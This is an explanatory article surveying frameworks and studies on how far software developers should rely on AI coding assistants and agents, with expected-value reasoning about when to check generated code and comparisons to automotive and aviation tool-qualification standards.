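# Reliance-control frameworks for developers who use AI coding assistants

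## What does it mean to rely on generated code to the right degree?

A reliance-control framework is a scheme for deciding how far a software developer should depend on AI-generated code, which decisions the developer keeps, and where a person or an automatic test must check the code before it is used. Most of these frameworks date from 2026, and most come from interviews or analysis and have had little testing. They are based on the idea that developers can depend on generated code too much or too little. A developer who accepts everything will release defects that a brief review would have caught, while one who checks every line repeatedly may save no effort over writing the program by hand.

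### From a line to a pull request

AI coding tools come in three forms. The oldest is inline completion, which GitHub Copilot made popular. The tool shows suggested code as pale text at the cursor, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores it. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 developers about such tools in the summer of 2022, when the tools suggested the rest of a line or function. Next came chat, where the developer describes a problem and copies back whatever looks useful, typically a block of code or a whole file.

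A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps towards a stated goal. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the model acts through compilers, test frameworks and version control, receives the results, and continues until the task counts as complete. Other developers usually see the work as a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code.

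With agents, developers must decide whether to accept much more code at once. A developer who accepts the end of a line was already thinking about that line and can often see at once whether the suggestion fits, but an agent's pull request may change twenty files to solve a problem the developer has not yet thought through. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI assistance, where a human remains the main decision-maker, from AI authorship, where an AI system has produced a substantial part of the change. They add that reviewers rarely know whether a person or an AI wrote a given line. Findings about code-completion tools may therefore not apply to agents. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for measures of reliance that work for outputs of different sizes and across many turns of a conversation.

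### Trust, reliance and control

Research on automation distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, though people say "I trust Copilot" and "I use what Copilot gives me" almost interchangeably. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A developer trusts a coding tool if they expect its output to be good enough for the purpose. Reliance is what the developer does with that output, such as accepting it with or without checking it.

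Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The opposite can also happen in coding, when a developer with a deadline in an hour merges code that they half suspect is wrong.

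Control is the developer's power to decide which code to write, change and release. Developers exercise it at control points, which are fixed moments when a person or an automatic check can stop, change or approve AI work. Examples include the approval of a pull request and a test run that blocks a faulty change.

Developers can rely heavily on AI agents and still keep firm control. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mostly refused to practice *vibe coding*, the popular name for letting an agent write the program while the human more or less forgets that the code exists. They enjoyed using agents and gave them real work, but they directed the agents through plans and supervision and kept the design decisions for themselves. In *Towards an Appropriate Level of Reliance on AI*, Ferino, Hoda and colleagues (2026) pair reliance and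 control in a single preliminary framework because the two can vary separately.

### When trust fits the tool

Lee and See's central idea is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability, and distrust it when their trust falls short of that capability. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the tool is on each task.

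They add two properties that matter a good deal for code. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the tool can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular time. Suppose a tool is excellent at routine web forms and poor at code in which several processes share memory. A developer who trusts it moderately on everything may be well calibrated on average but check the forms too much and the shared-memory code too little. The tool's reliability can also change over time, with a new version of the model or an unfamiliar codebase, without the developer's habits changing.

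The terms for the resulting mistakes are older. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation *misuse* and say that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation. They write that false alarms commonly cause it, often because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. *Abuse*, their third term, is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on human performance, leaving the operator whatever work the machine doesn't do. A modern example might be a software team whose manager brings in agents and leaves the developers to approve the output all day.

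Lee and See connect the two accounts by suggesting that overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust may lead to disuse. In one of their examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In another, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined their potential benefit.

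### Too much and too little, for code

In programming, overreliance is accepting AI output that the developer should have checked or rejected. Underreliance is rejecting, redoing or over-checking output that was good enough. Appropriate reliance is using output when it is good enough and checking, correcting or rejecting it when it is not. Rahman and colleagues give concrete versions of both errors in pull request review: approving plausible code without adequate scrutiny, and rejecting a useful contribution despite sufficient evidence.

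*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) extends the question of appropriate reliance beyond program code to tests written by agents. Overreliance here could mean accepting an agent's tests and summaries as assurance without challenging them enough. This error is easy to miss because a long list of passing tests looks like the result of caution.

Developers can also start relying on a tool before there is any output to check, so a developer who verifies every function can still have let the tool choose the approach. The engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) generally evaluated generated material with appropriate care, but when they needed information, they increasingly turned to language models before documentation or colleagues.

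These definitions depend on what "should have" and "good enough" mean, and researchers disagree about that. Under what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the traditional view, following incorrect advice is overreliance and ignoring correct advice is underreliance. Under a newer view, what matters is whether people can tell the two kinds of advice apart, and rejecting wrong advice and reaching the right decision independently counts in their favour. The difference matters when a tool is accurate, because someone who follows it blindly will be right most of the time without using any judgement. Both views suit an experimenter who knows the right answers, but a developer at work must decide whether to check the code without knowing whether it is sound.

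### Why acceptance is a poor stand-in for trust

Software engineering researchers have mostly overlooked these distinctions. For *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025; journal version April 2026), Baltes, Speith and colleagues collected 2,670 papers published between 2022 and 2024 in three leading software engineering conferences and two leading journals. Only 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Of those, three defined it, and one used an established model of trust, Lee and See's. In a smaller sample from the neighbouring discipline of information systems, 20 of 24 papers built on an existing model.

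A search for one word in titles and abstracts will miss some relevant work. The paper concedes that it may have overlooked implicit definitions and that it did not search security venues. The gap is wide enough that these omissions probably change little.

The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that developers accept, became the substitute measure. Tool vendors can log it easily. Baltes and colleagues point out that some of the papers equating trust with adoption or acceptance have co-authors at companies with a commercial interest in adoption, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

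One problem with the measure is that acceptance also depends on things other than trust, such as time pressure, the kind of task and the consequences if the code fails. Many developers say they distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. Developers may also accept code provisionally. One developer interviewed by Wang and colleagues expected that some suggestions would not even compile, but trusted the tool because it was always possible to go back and modify the result. That developer and a careless one would look the same in a log of accepted suggestions.

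A more serious problem is that even if acceptance rate tracked trust perfectly, it would not show whether the trust was deserved. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are good. One developer reads them all and accepts only the 80 good ones. Another accepts 80 at random, which on average means accepting 16 bad suggestions and rejecting 16 good ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%. Baltes and colleagues make a related point using a distinction from philosophy. Trust is well-grounded when it matches the tool's real quality and justified when it rests on good evidence. Trust can be either one without the other, so a developer may trust a tool to exactly the right degree by luck.

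The review cites an argument that behavioural measures such as the acceptance rate can serve as proxies when researchers compare two ways of presenting suggestions, or two groups under the same conditions. A manager can learn very little from the acceptance rate about whether a team relies on its tools appropriately. Judging that requires other measures.

### When a check pays

A developer deciding whether to check a particular change can get a rough answer from an ordinary expected-value calculation. A check pays when

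p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains a defect, d is the chance that the check finds the defect if it is there, L is the loss if the defect escapes, and c is the cost of the check. Strictly, L should be the extra loss from letting the defect escape, over and above the cost of fixing it now.

Suppose the probability p that the code contains a defect is 5%, and the probability d that a check catches it is 60%. The check then has a 3% chance of finding a defect. If an escaped defect would cause 40 hours of work, the check saves an average of 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 hours. If it would cause 5 hours of work, the check saves an average of 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. A check that takes 30 minutes breaks even when an escaped defect would cause just under 17 hours of work. Skipping it in the first case would therefore be overreliance, and doing it in the second would be underreliance,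 even though the code, the tool and the developer's trust in the tool are the same.

This comparison determines what a developer "should have" done, as the definitions require, without knowing which code is correct. Checking 100 low-stakes changes would take 50 hours and save about 15. A developer who skips those checks will let through about five defects, and an observer who judges each decision by its outcome will call those five cases overreliance, even though skipping the checks was the right policy. Checking 100 high-stakes changes would also take 50 hours but save about 120, so checking is the right policy for them.

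Each repeated check is worth less than the one before. If the first check of a high-stakes change finds nothing, the chance of a remaining defect falls from 5% to about 2%. A second check that is equally good and fully independent is then worth just under 30 minutes. In practice it is worth less, because someone who misread the code once is likely to misread it the same way again.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The probability of a defect, p, rises with the amount of code: if each of ten functions has an independent 5% chance of a defect, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 40%. This is one reason habits that were harmless with single-line completions can be reckless with a pull request.

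Size and complexity also tend to lower d. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers, in which more complex code led participants to accept more incorrect revisions. A reader who cannot follow the code has hardly any chance of finding a subtle fault in it. Some of the software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) were close to this point. One found the AI extremely helpful but "still didn't understand what we were exactly doing".

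People also seem to be poor judges of their own d. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts in which researchers who program described one use of an AI tool and how they decided the result was acceptable. In 52.8% of the accounts, they ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Participants' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably linked to the methods they reported, but it was linked to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. These are recollections of single episodes, so some checks may have gone unmentioned. Still, running a program mostly catches defects that make it crash, and can miss errors such as a wrong number in a results table.

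The developer may not bear all of the loss L. Baltes and colleagues observe that software defects surface late and often become a problem for someone else, such as a reviewer, a security team, the users, or whoever maintains the code after its author has left the company. If a developer would bear only 5 of the 40 hours, a 30-minute check seems like a waste to that developer, even though it saves the organisation far more time than it takes. A developer can therefore know exactly how reliable the tool is and still check too little.

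Later safeguards lower L, but developers can overestimate them. Baltes and colleagues call it "trust laundering" when weak trust in an AI's output turns into strong trust in the surrounding tests and reviews. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer believes the team's later checks will catch nine out of ten defects with negligible time and effort. The expected loss drops from 40 hours to 4, and the developer's own check seems worth about 7 minutes. If the later checks actually catch only half the defects, the developer's check is worth 36 minutes. If an agent wrote the tests as well as the code, the developer has less reason to assume a high catch rate.

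Finally, the formula counts only defects, but reading code also helps developers understand it. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats understanding the code as the goal and accepts that the right level of reliance for understanding may differ from the right level for productivity, so someone has to decide which takes priority. A team can include understanding in the calculation by giving it a value in minutes. In the case above where the 30-minute check saves 21 minutes less than it takes, the check becomes worthwhile if understanding the code is worth more than 21 minutes to the people who will maintain it.

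## What levels of reliance have been proposed for developers?

Few developers will estimate a defect rate and a loss before every change, so several research groups have proposed levels of reliance, which are broad settings that a developer or team can choose before work starts. The schemes differ in whether they measure how much control the developer keeps, how much of the work the AI takes over, or what role the tool's design gives its user. One scheme lists what AI may and may not do in each kind of work instead of defining levels.

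### The reliance-control framework

In April 2026, Ferino and colleagues proposed a preliminary framework with two dimensions, reliance on AI and control over the work. They argue that a developer's level of control can reveal overreliance and underreliance. Developers who give up too much control are probably relying on the tool too heavily and may lose critical thinking skills over time, while those who keep too much may miss gains in productivity and quality.

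The framework comes from 22 interviews. *Walking the Tightrope of LLMs for Software Development* (Ferino, Hoda and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same interviews in detail, and the developers' accounts illustrate different degrees of control.

Self-reliance, at one end of the range, means developers do the work without the tool. Some interviewees occasionally switched off AI suggestions to exercise their own coding skills.

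Under balanced control, developers use the tool but think for themselves about what it produces. When one developer got a wrong answer, they would check whether the prompt had lacked information. A data analyst used models to find other, sometimes more concise, ways to do a task.

At the other end, developers give the tool control of the task. A data engineer described an extension for Databricks, a data-processing platform, that detects a missing line or file path and offers to correct it and rerun the code.

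The interview study also uses the label "cautious reliance" for generating pull requests and reviewing code. Consistent with this label, one software engineer had a rule of putting generated code into production only after understanding it, because they would have to fix any failure.

The right level seems to depend on what the developer wants from the task. For debugging, brainstorming and looking up information, the researchers link handing over control to savings in time and effort, and balanced control to learning. However, they also link handing over control to a better understanding of existing code. Still, someone fixing an urgent fault and someone learning an unfamiliar system could reasonably choose different levels for the same bug.

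The interviews also led to advice for team leads. One recommendation is to prohibit language models from merging code into the main branch, the shared version from which a team usually releases its software, so that a person stays accountable. Another is to write a policy on AI use, since four of the 22 interviewees either worked for organisations without one or didn't know of one. Team leads may also need to protect mentoring. Fifteen interviewees said models reduced interruptions at work, and one analyst felt able to ask busy senior colleagues only a certain number of questions a day. If juniors take those questions to a model instead, they lose some contact with experienced developers.

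The most direct suggestion for teachers came from an interviewee who thought novices learning with a model should do most of the work themselves. Students would then start near self-reliance and get more help as their skills grow. The study did not test whether any of this advice improves learning or code.

### What the interviews can support

The first author interviewed six novices in October and November 2024, thirteen more practitioners between April and June 2025, and a final three in September 2025. The interviews lasted 34 to 58 minutes. The researchers recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and referrals from other participants. Ten interviewees lived in Australia and four in Brazil, and their jobs ranged from web development to data analysis.

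Most of the interviewees were early in their careers. The study's text gives the number with five years of professional experience or less as 13, but its table of participants shows 18. Either way, the framework draws mainly on people still building their skills, which may explain why learning and skill loss came up so much in the interviews. The researchers suggest interviewing IT and project managers next.

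They analysed the transcripts using socio-technical grounded theory, a method for building general ideas from interviews. The first author labelled passages, compared the labels across interviews, and grouped similar ones into concepts and then broader categories. The second author gave detailed feedback. This method is good for finding out what kinds of control developers talk about, but it can't show how common each kind is or whether developers at one level produce better code than those at another. Interviewees may also have described themselves as more careful than they are in practice.

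### From chat to agents

Eighteen of the 22 interviewees used ChatGPT, seven used GitHub Copilot, seven used Claude, and two used Cursor, a code editor built around AI. Many used several tools. The counts don't show which features they used, so a few may have worked with agents, but much of what they described was asking a model questions or accepting small suggestions.

Chat gives developers some control by default, because they have to select the code, copy it, decide where it belongs and run it, and they may notice a problem at each step. An agent can do all of this itself. To keep the same control, someone has to make the agent stop, for example by requiring approval of its plan or blocking its changes until a person has reviewed them.

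The top level of the scale also now covers a wider range of tools. The example of handing over control was the Databricks extension, which corrected a small mistake only after the developer clicked a button. An agent that edits twenty files overnight would be at the same level, although its mistakes could do far more damage. Some of the interviewees' reasons for caution are also out of date. They thought models could give only general debugging advice because the models couldn't run the code, but agents can now run it.

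The engineer's rule about understanding production code still applies, though it is harder to follow when the code arrives faster. One question in the interview study is how many agents a developer can sustainably supervise at once, which hardly arises with a single chat window. Ferino and colleagues call for research on the levels of control that current and emerging tools support. Until someone does that research, their framework is more useful for chat assistants than for agents.

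### Can reliance and control vary separately?

The framework requires reliance and control to be different enough to justify separate dimensions, but correlated closely enough for a developer's level of control to indicate excessive reliance.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes junior developers who reviewed AI output before accepting it and refused to use what they didn't understand. Some recognised that their independence partly depended on the tool. One felt capable of anything with AI and added, "But without it, no". These developers may control each change while depending on AI to be able to work at all.

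Judging reliance only by developers' control over output can also miss reliance that begins earlier. The engineers who asked language models first still checked the generated material, so watching only how they reviewed code would not reveal a problem. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* concludes that appropriate reliance also means knowing when to turn to documentation, experience or colleagues instead of a language model.

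Reliance and control can each be high or low, in any combination. Experienced developers who direct agents through detailed plans rely heavily on AI and keep firm control, while vibe coding combines heavy reliance with little control. Someone who writes code by hand relies little on AI and has firm control. Having little reliance and little control is stranger, but it could happen to a developer who never uses AI if colleagues keep merging unreviewed AI code into the system that the developer maintains.

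The volume of generated code limits how much control developers can keep while relying heavily on agents. If a developer can carefully read 200 lines of code an hour and several agents together produce 3,000 lines a day, reading each day's output would take 15 hours. The developer can still control the plan, the design and the tests, but not every line. A claim that a developer "has control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decisions the developer controls.

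### Would two observers agree?

For a level to guide a team, two people watching the same developer should usually choose the same one. That may be hard with the reliance-control framework, because the interview study links the benefits of one task, generating pull requests, to handing over control, balanced control and cautious reliance.

A developer might rewrite an agent's plan, let the agent edit twelve files and then read only the tests. An observer who cares about design decisions would call this balanced control, while one who cares about who has read the code would say the developer has handed control to the agent. Both descriptions are accurate. The observers would probably agree more often if they classified individual decisions rather than whole sessions, such as who chose the approach, who read the changes and who approved the merge. Sorting developers into reliance personas,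 or typical styles of working with AI, has a similar problem when a developer's style changes with the task.

Researchers could test this by asking two observers to class the same recorded sessions. Simple percentage agreement would flatter the scheme. If each observer puts 70% of sessions under "handing over control" and 30% under "balanced control", they will agree on 58% of sessions by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

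kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the observers agree on 80% of sessions, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. That is only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, a weak basis for telling a particular developer to change habits.

### Does delegation with strong tests count as overreliance?

Suppose a developer lets an agent make a large change, reads none of the code and trusts excellent automated tests. This looks like overreliance if the measure is how much control the developer has over the code. Under the traditional definition, which *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) also uses, the developer overrelies only when the accepted code is wrong.

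The earlier expected-value calculation gives a more useful answer. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 changes by the agent contain a defect and the tests catch 180 of them. Of the 820 changes that pass, 20 (about 2.4%) are faulty. A human review that catches 60% of the remaining defects would save an average of about 4 minutes per change if an escaped defect causes 5 hours of work, and about 35 minutes if it causes 40 hours. If the review takes 30 minutes, skipping it is sensible in the 5-hour case and a slight mistake in the 40-hour case.

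If the tests catch only half of the defects, 100 of the 900 changes that pass are faulty, or about 11%. The same review is then worth 20 minutes when a missed defect is quick to fix and 2 hours 40 minutes when it is slow to fix. Skipping the review in the second case would be serious overreliance.

In all these cases, the developer has given up the same amount of control, so an observer also has to know how good the tests are and how serious a failure would be. One interviewee in the study by Ferino and colleagues warned that generated tests could give a false sense of security.

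Developers can overrely on a tool even when they give up very little control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) discusses levels of autonomy by Morris and colleagues and warns of over-reliance even at Level 1. A developer who accepts a wrong one-line completion without looking has overrelied on the tool, despite controlling nearly everything else. The level of control is best treated as a sign of where a team should look more closely.

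### Levels based on how much work the AI takes over

The delegated-autonomy spectrum, proposed by Mersch, Johns and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice*, has six levels:

1. **Manual development:** people write and review everything.
2. **Assistive completion:** AI helps with small, local tasks such as completing a line.
3. **Guided copilot:** the developer asks for a function or class, and AI drafts it in small changes that the developer reviews.
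4. **Task-level orchestration:** the developer supplies a goal or a ticket, and AI plans the work, edits several files and runs tests under human oversight.
5. **Vibe coding:** the developer describes the general intent and chooses among the results, leaning on automatic tests for protection.
6. **Autonomous agents:** agents start tasks themselves and propose merges, while people do little beyond reviewing and handling escalations.

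Engineers often move between levels within a session, which Mersch and colleagues regard as a way of keeping control. A developer might let AI explore freely while looking for a solution, then take smaller steps when finishing it. Good tests, well-structured code and plenty of documentation allow more autonomy, while security and compliance requirements limit it. The researchers advise teams to review the level regularly and connect it to branch protection rules, which block changes to shared code until they meet set conditions.

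These conditions make the spectrum more useful than a plain ranking of tools, but they can conflict. In a well-tested payment system, for example, the tests are a reason to give the AI assistant more autonomy, but the security risks are a reason to give it less. The researchers don't say how to weigh the conditions, so two sensible teams could choose different levels.

Their case studies come from three companies. At EKS, a small research team spent two weeks vibe coding in a programming language that the organisers had chosen because it was unfamiliar. The team produced prototypes quickly, but many members couldn't explain the code, and the AI sometimes overwrote solutions that worked. It's hard to say how much of the confusion came from vibe coding and how much from the unfamiliar language.

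Vaadin, a software company with 101 employees, combined AI use with training, shared guidelines and its normal review process. Its developers merged 219 of 230 recorded AI-assisted pull requests, after the author and the code's owners had reviewed each one. This suggests that AI-assisted work can fit into an ordinary process, but merged changes may still contain defects.

At Siemens, 500 volunteers tried a coding agent for five months. Feedback was positive in 73.3% of cases for understanding large codebases, 62.2% for suggesting improvements to the code's structure, and 58.8% for making those improvements. This fits the advice to adjust autonomy to the task, but the evidence is thin. Six surveys drew 405 responses in total, or about 68 per survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. None of the companies had the same developers do comparable tasks at different levels, which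 would show whether a team had chosen the right level.

### Levels based on the user's role

Scales like these are older than AI coding tools. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present a recent version for AI agents, defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user.

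They separate autonomy from capability, so a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency but has high autonomy if it processes calculations all day without supervision.

Each of their five levels takes its name from the user's role:

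1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can comment or pause the work but may be unable to edit it directly.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only in specified risky situations that need permission.
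5. **Observer:** the user can only monitor the agent.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, given to an agent whose model and tools stay the same. As an operator, the user decides what to read and which data to analyse, while the agent suggests search terms and code. As a consultant, the user reviews the agent's plan and asks for changes. Someone who builds or sets up an agent can therefore choose its level of autonomy, and doesn't have to raise it each time the model improves.

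Feng's levels describe how much control a tool offers, whereas the reliance-control framework is about how much control a developer keeps. Two people should find Feng's levels easier to agree on because they can inspect the tool, for example to see whether it lets the user take over. But the tool's design doesn't show how people behave. A developer who approves every request within two seconds is an approver by design but in practice little more than an observer.

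ARC uses the five levels to classify the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter governance for more autonomous agents. These levels apply to the whole agent, while oversight tiers apply to individual changes. The same agent can make changes as different as correcting a spelling mistake and altering a login system.

### Rules for each kind of work

*What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 guidelines drawn from a 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers about where they wanted AI and where they resisted it. Of the guidelines, 29 cover particular kinds of work and six apply to all kinds.

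Many of the guidelines cover both how developers should use AI and what they should require of it. For example, developers should use AI to create changes in increments that a person can review, and require it to hold consequential changes for human approval. Other guidelines limit or prohibit certain uses. AI should not finalise security-critical decisions, certify the quality of its own output or change production systems (the live systems that customers use) on its own.

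In August and September 2026, 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, and Pfizer rated the guidelines. They called a guideline clear in 92% of ratings, called it relevant in 91% and said they wanted to adopt it in 89%. These percentages exclude "unsure" answers, which made up 6% of all ratings. Microsoft's response rate was 8.3%, so developers with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part.

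In development, quality and operations work, between 88% and 98% of participants wanted to adopt each use-and-demand guideline, compared with 83% to 86% for each prohibition. One participant wanted agents to have access to production systems as long as a human stayed in control. Another doubted that people could keep up with checking AI output and wanted better automatic evaluations to decide which output is accepted.

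Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have endorsed guidelines they wouldn't keep following in daily work. They leave to future research whether agents that follow the guidelines improve developers' results.

The guidelines are more specific than a level because they specify what a developer should keep back in a given task. But applying them depends on how the developer interprets "consequential". One developer may think a new rounding rule for refunds is routine, while another sees a change that could cost customers money, so they can agree on the guideline and still stop the agent at different points.

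### One agent under four schemes

Suppose an online shop gives an agent a ticket to rewrite its payment module. The agent plans the work, edits 14 files, writes and runs its own tests, and opens a pull request. It asks for permission only before using the live card-processing account. The developer reads the agent's summary, sees that the tests pass, and merges the code. The table applies each scheme's definitions to this case.

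| Scheme | Classification | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance-control framework | Control handed over | Probable overreliance, because the developer merged payment code without understanding it |
| Delegated-autonomy spectrum | Level 4 because the work began with a ticket, or level 5 because the developer leaned on tests | Less autonomy, because payment code is sensitive |
| Levels by user role | Level 4, approver | A lower level may suit the task better, since mistakes with payments are costly |
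| Use-and-demand guidelines | No level; several demands unmet | Smaller changes, an independent check, and a human decision on security |

A change in the developer's behaviour can change the level under some schemes but not others. If the developer went back and studied all 14 files before merging, the reliance-control framework would suggest balanced control, and level 4 would clearly fit better than level 5 on the delegated-autonomy spectrum. The developer would also meet the requirement for a human decision on security. The level by user role would stay the same because the agent's design has not changed.

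If the shop adds strong tests written by someone else, the developer has a better reason to delegate, and the spectrum allows for more autonomy. The agent also no longer certifies its own work. The guidelines still require a person to make the final security decisions, however good the tests are. Whether that approval is worthwhile depends on how often the tests miss a fault and how much money a faulty payment could lose.

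## How can a rule decide how much checking a change gets?

A guideline that a person should approve every consequential change leaves each developer to decide what counts as consequential. A team can settle this in advance with a rule that sets the required checks based on a few facts about each change. Makers of cars and aircraft have long applied similar rules to compilers, code generators and test tools. A 2026 proposal for banks applies the idea to individual changes by AI agents.

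### How carmakers classify their tools

A faulty compiler can put an error into braking software that engineers wrote correctly. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, therefore requires carmakers to evaluate their software tools and qualify some of them. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it works well enough for its job, for example by testing it extensively.

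The evaluation starts with the tool's possible impact. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, reduce this to whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or stop people from noticing an existing fault. If it could do neither, the tool has no impact (TI1). Otherwise the tool has an impact (TI2), and the engineers list the ways it could fail and the checks that would catch each failure.

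They then rate how far they can depend on those checks. Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, gives the three ratings: high confidence that the checks will prevent or detect a failure (TD1), medium confidence (TD2), and everything else (TD3). Impact and detection together give the tool confidence level, or TCL:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

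Validas explains in *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* that TCL1 is the highest level of confidence. Only tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification.

Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a program that compresses files for release, which has an impact because it could corrupt a file that goes into the car. If the team unpacks the archive and compares every file with the original, it will almost certainly notice the damage, so the program can stay at TCL1. Without any such check, it would be at TCL3.

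Carmakers can therefore choose between qualifying a tool and adding checks after it. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools that an automotive project used to develop software. At first, 11 needed qualification. The engineers then added checks, such as reading a log of every compiler command, and only one tool still needed qualification. Most of the checks took little effort. Most of the researchers worked for Validas, which makes software for this kind of analysis, so they had a commercial reason to report savings. They also counted tools that needed qualification, not faults in cars.

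In terms of the earlier expected-value calculation, the detection rating is a rough version of d, the chance that a check finds a defect. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) represents the loss L. It runs from A to D as the danger from a failure rises, and it helps determine how a carmaker must qualify a tool. The engineers don't estimate p, the chance of a defect, but assume that anything that can go wrong with the tool will. This makes the method easier to apply to an AI coding tool, whose defect rate on a new task is usually unknown.

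### How aviation classifies its tools

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the qualification of tools. In *AC 20-115C* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised both as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that software meets its rules.

A team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to replace, reduce or automate a required activity and doesn't verify the output. The level of qualification depends on how critical the software is, from level A (the most critical) to level D, and on what the tool does. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists the levels as follows:

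| Use of the tool | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the team uses its result to drop or reduce another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The levels require very different amounts of effort. A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of the standards' users.

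*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains the middle row of the table. DO-178C requires several layers of verification so that one layer can catch what another misses. A team that drops a layer because of a tool's result depends more on that tool, even though the tool hasn't changed. The same reasoning could apply to AI code reviewers. A reviewer that comments on a pull request before a human reads it would need less evidence of reliability than one whose approval replaces the human review.

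Slotosch and colleagues point out that in aviation, unlike in the car standard, a tool's level doesn't depend on whether later steps would detect its errors. The difference is smaller in practice, because a team that independently verifies a tool's output doesn't have to qualify the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of compilers, which aircraft projects commonly use unqualified because they test the finished software.

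### What this means for AI coding tools

An AI agent that writes product code can insert an error, so a team would have to qualify the agent or check its output well. Qualification looks very difficult for now. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that AI output is probabilistic, while qualification relies on predictable tools. It also questions whether anyone can estimate how often an AI tool raises false alarms or misses errors. The slides conclude that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

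Unpredictable output is less of an obstacle if a team checks everything the agent produces. Human programmers are unpredictable too, and teams already check their work. The harder problem is making the checks independent of the agent.

Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes using AI to design, write, test and review car software with few human interventions. Conventional tools would check the results through static analysis, which examines code without running it, and code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run. Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical. A model could misread a requirement and write the same mistake into both the code and the tests. The tests could then pass with 100% coverage, because coverage doesn't show whether the expected answers are right. For conventional tools,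 Pothon suggests avoiding shared errors by using separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches.

Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* describes MISRA Copilot, a tool that finds violations of MISRA, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software. It proposes corrections as pull requests, and engineers accept or reject each one. In an early trial, the tool resolved 81.5% of violations automatically, and 97.1% of its code had correct syntax. The engineers' review remains important because a correction with correct syntax can still change what the program does.

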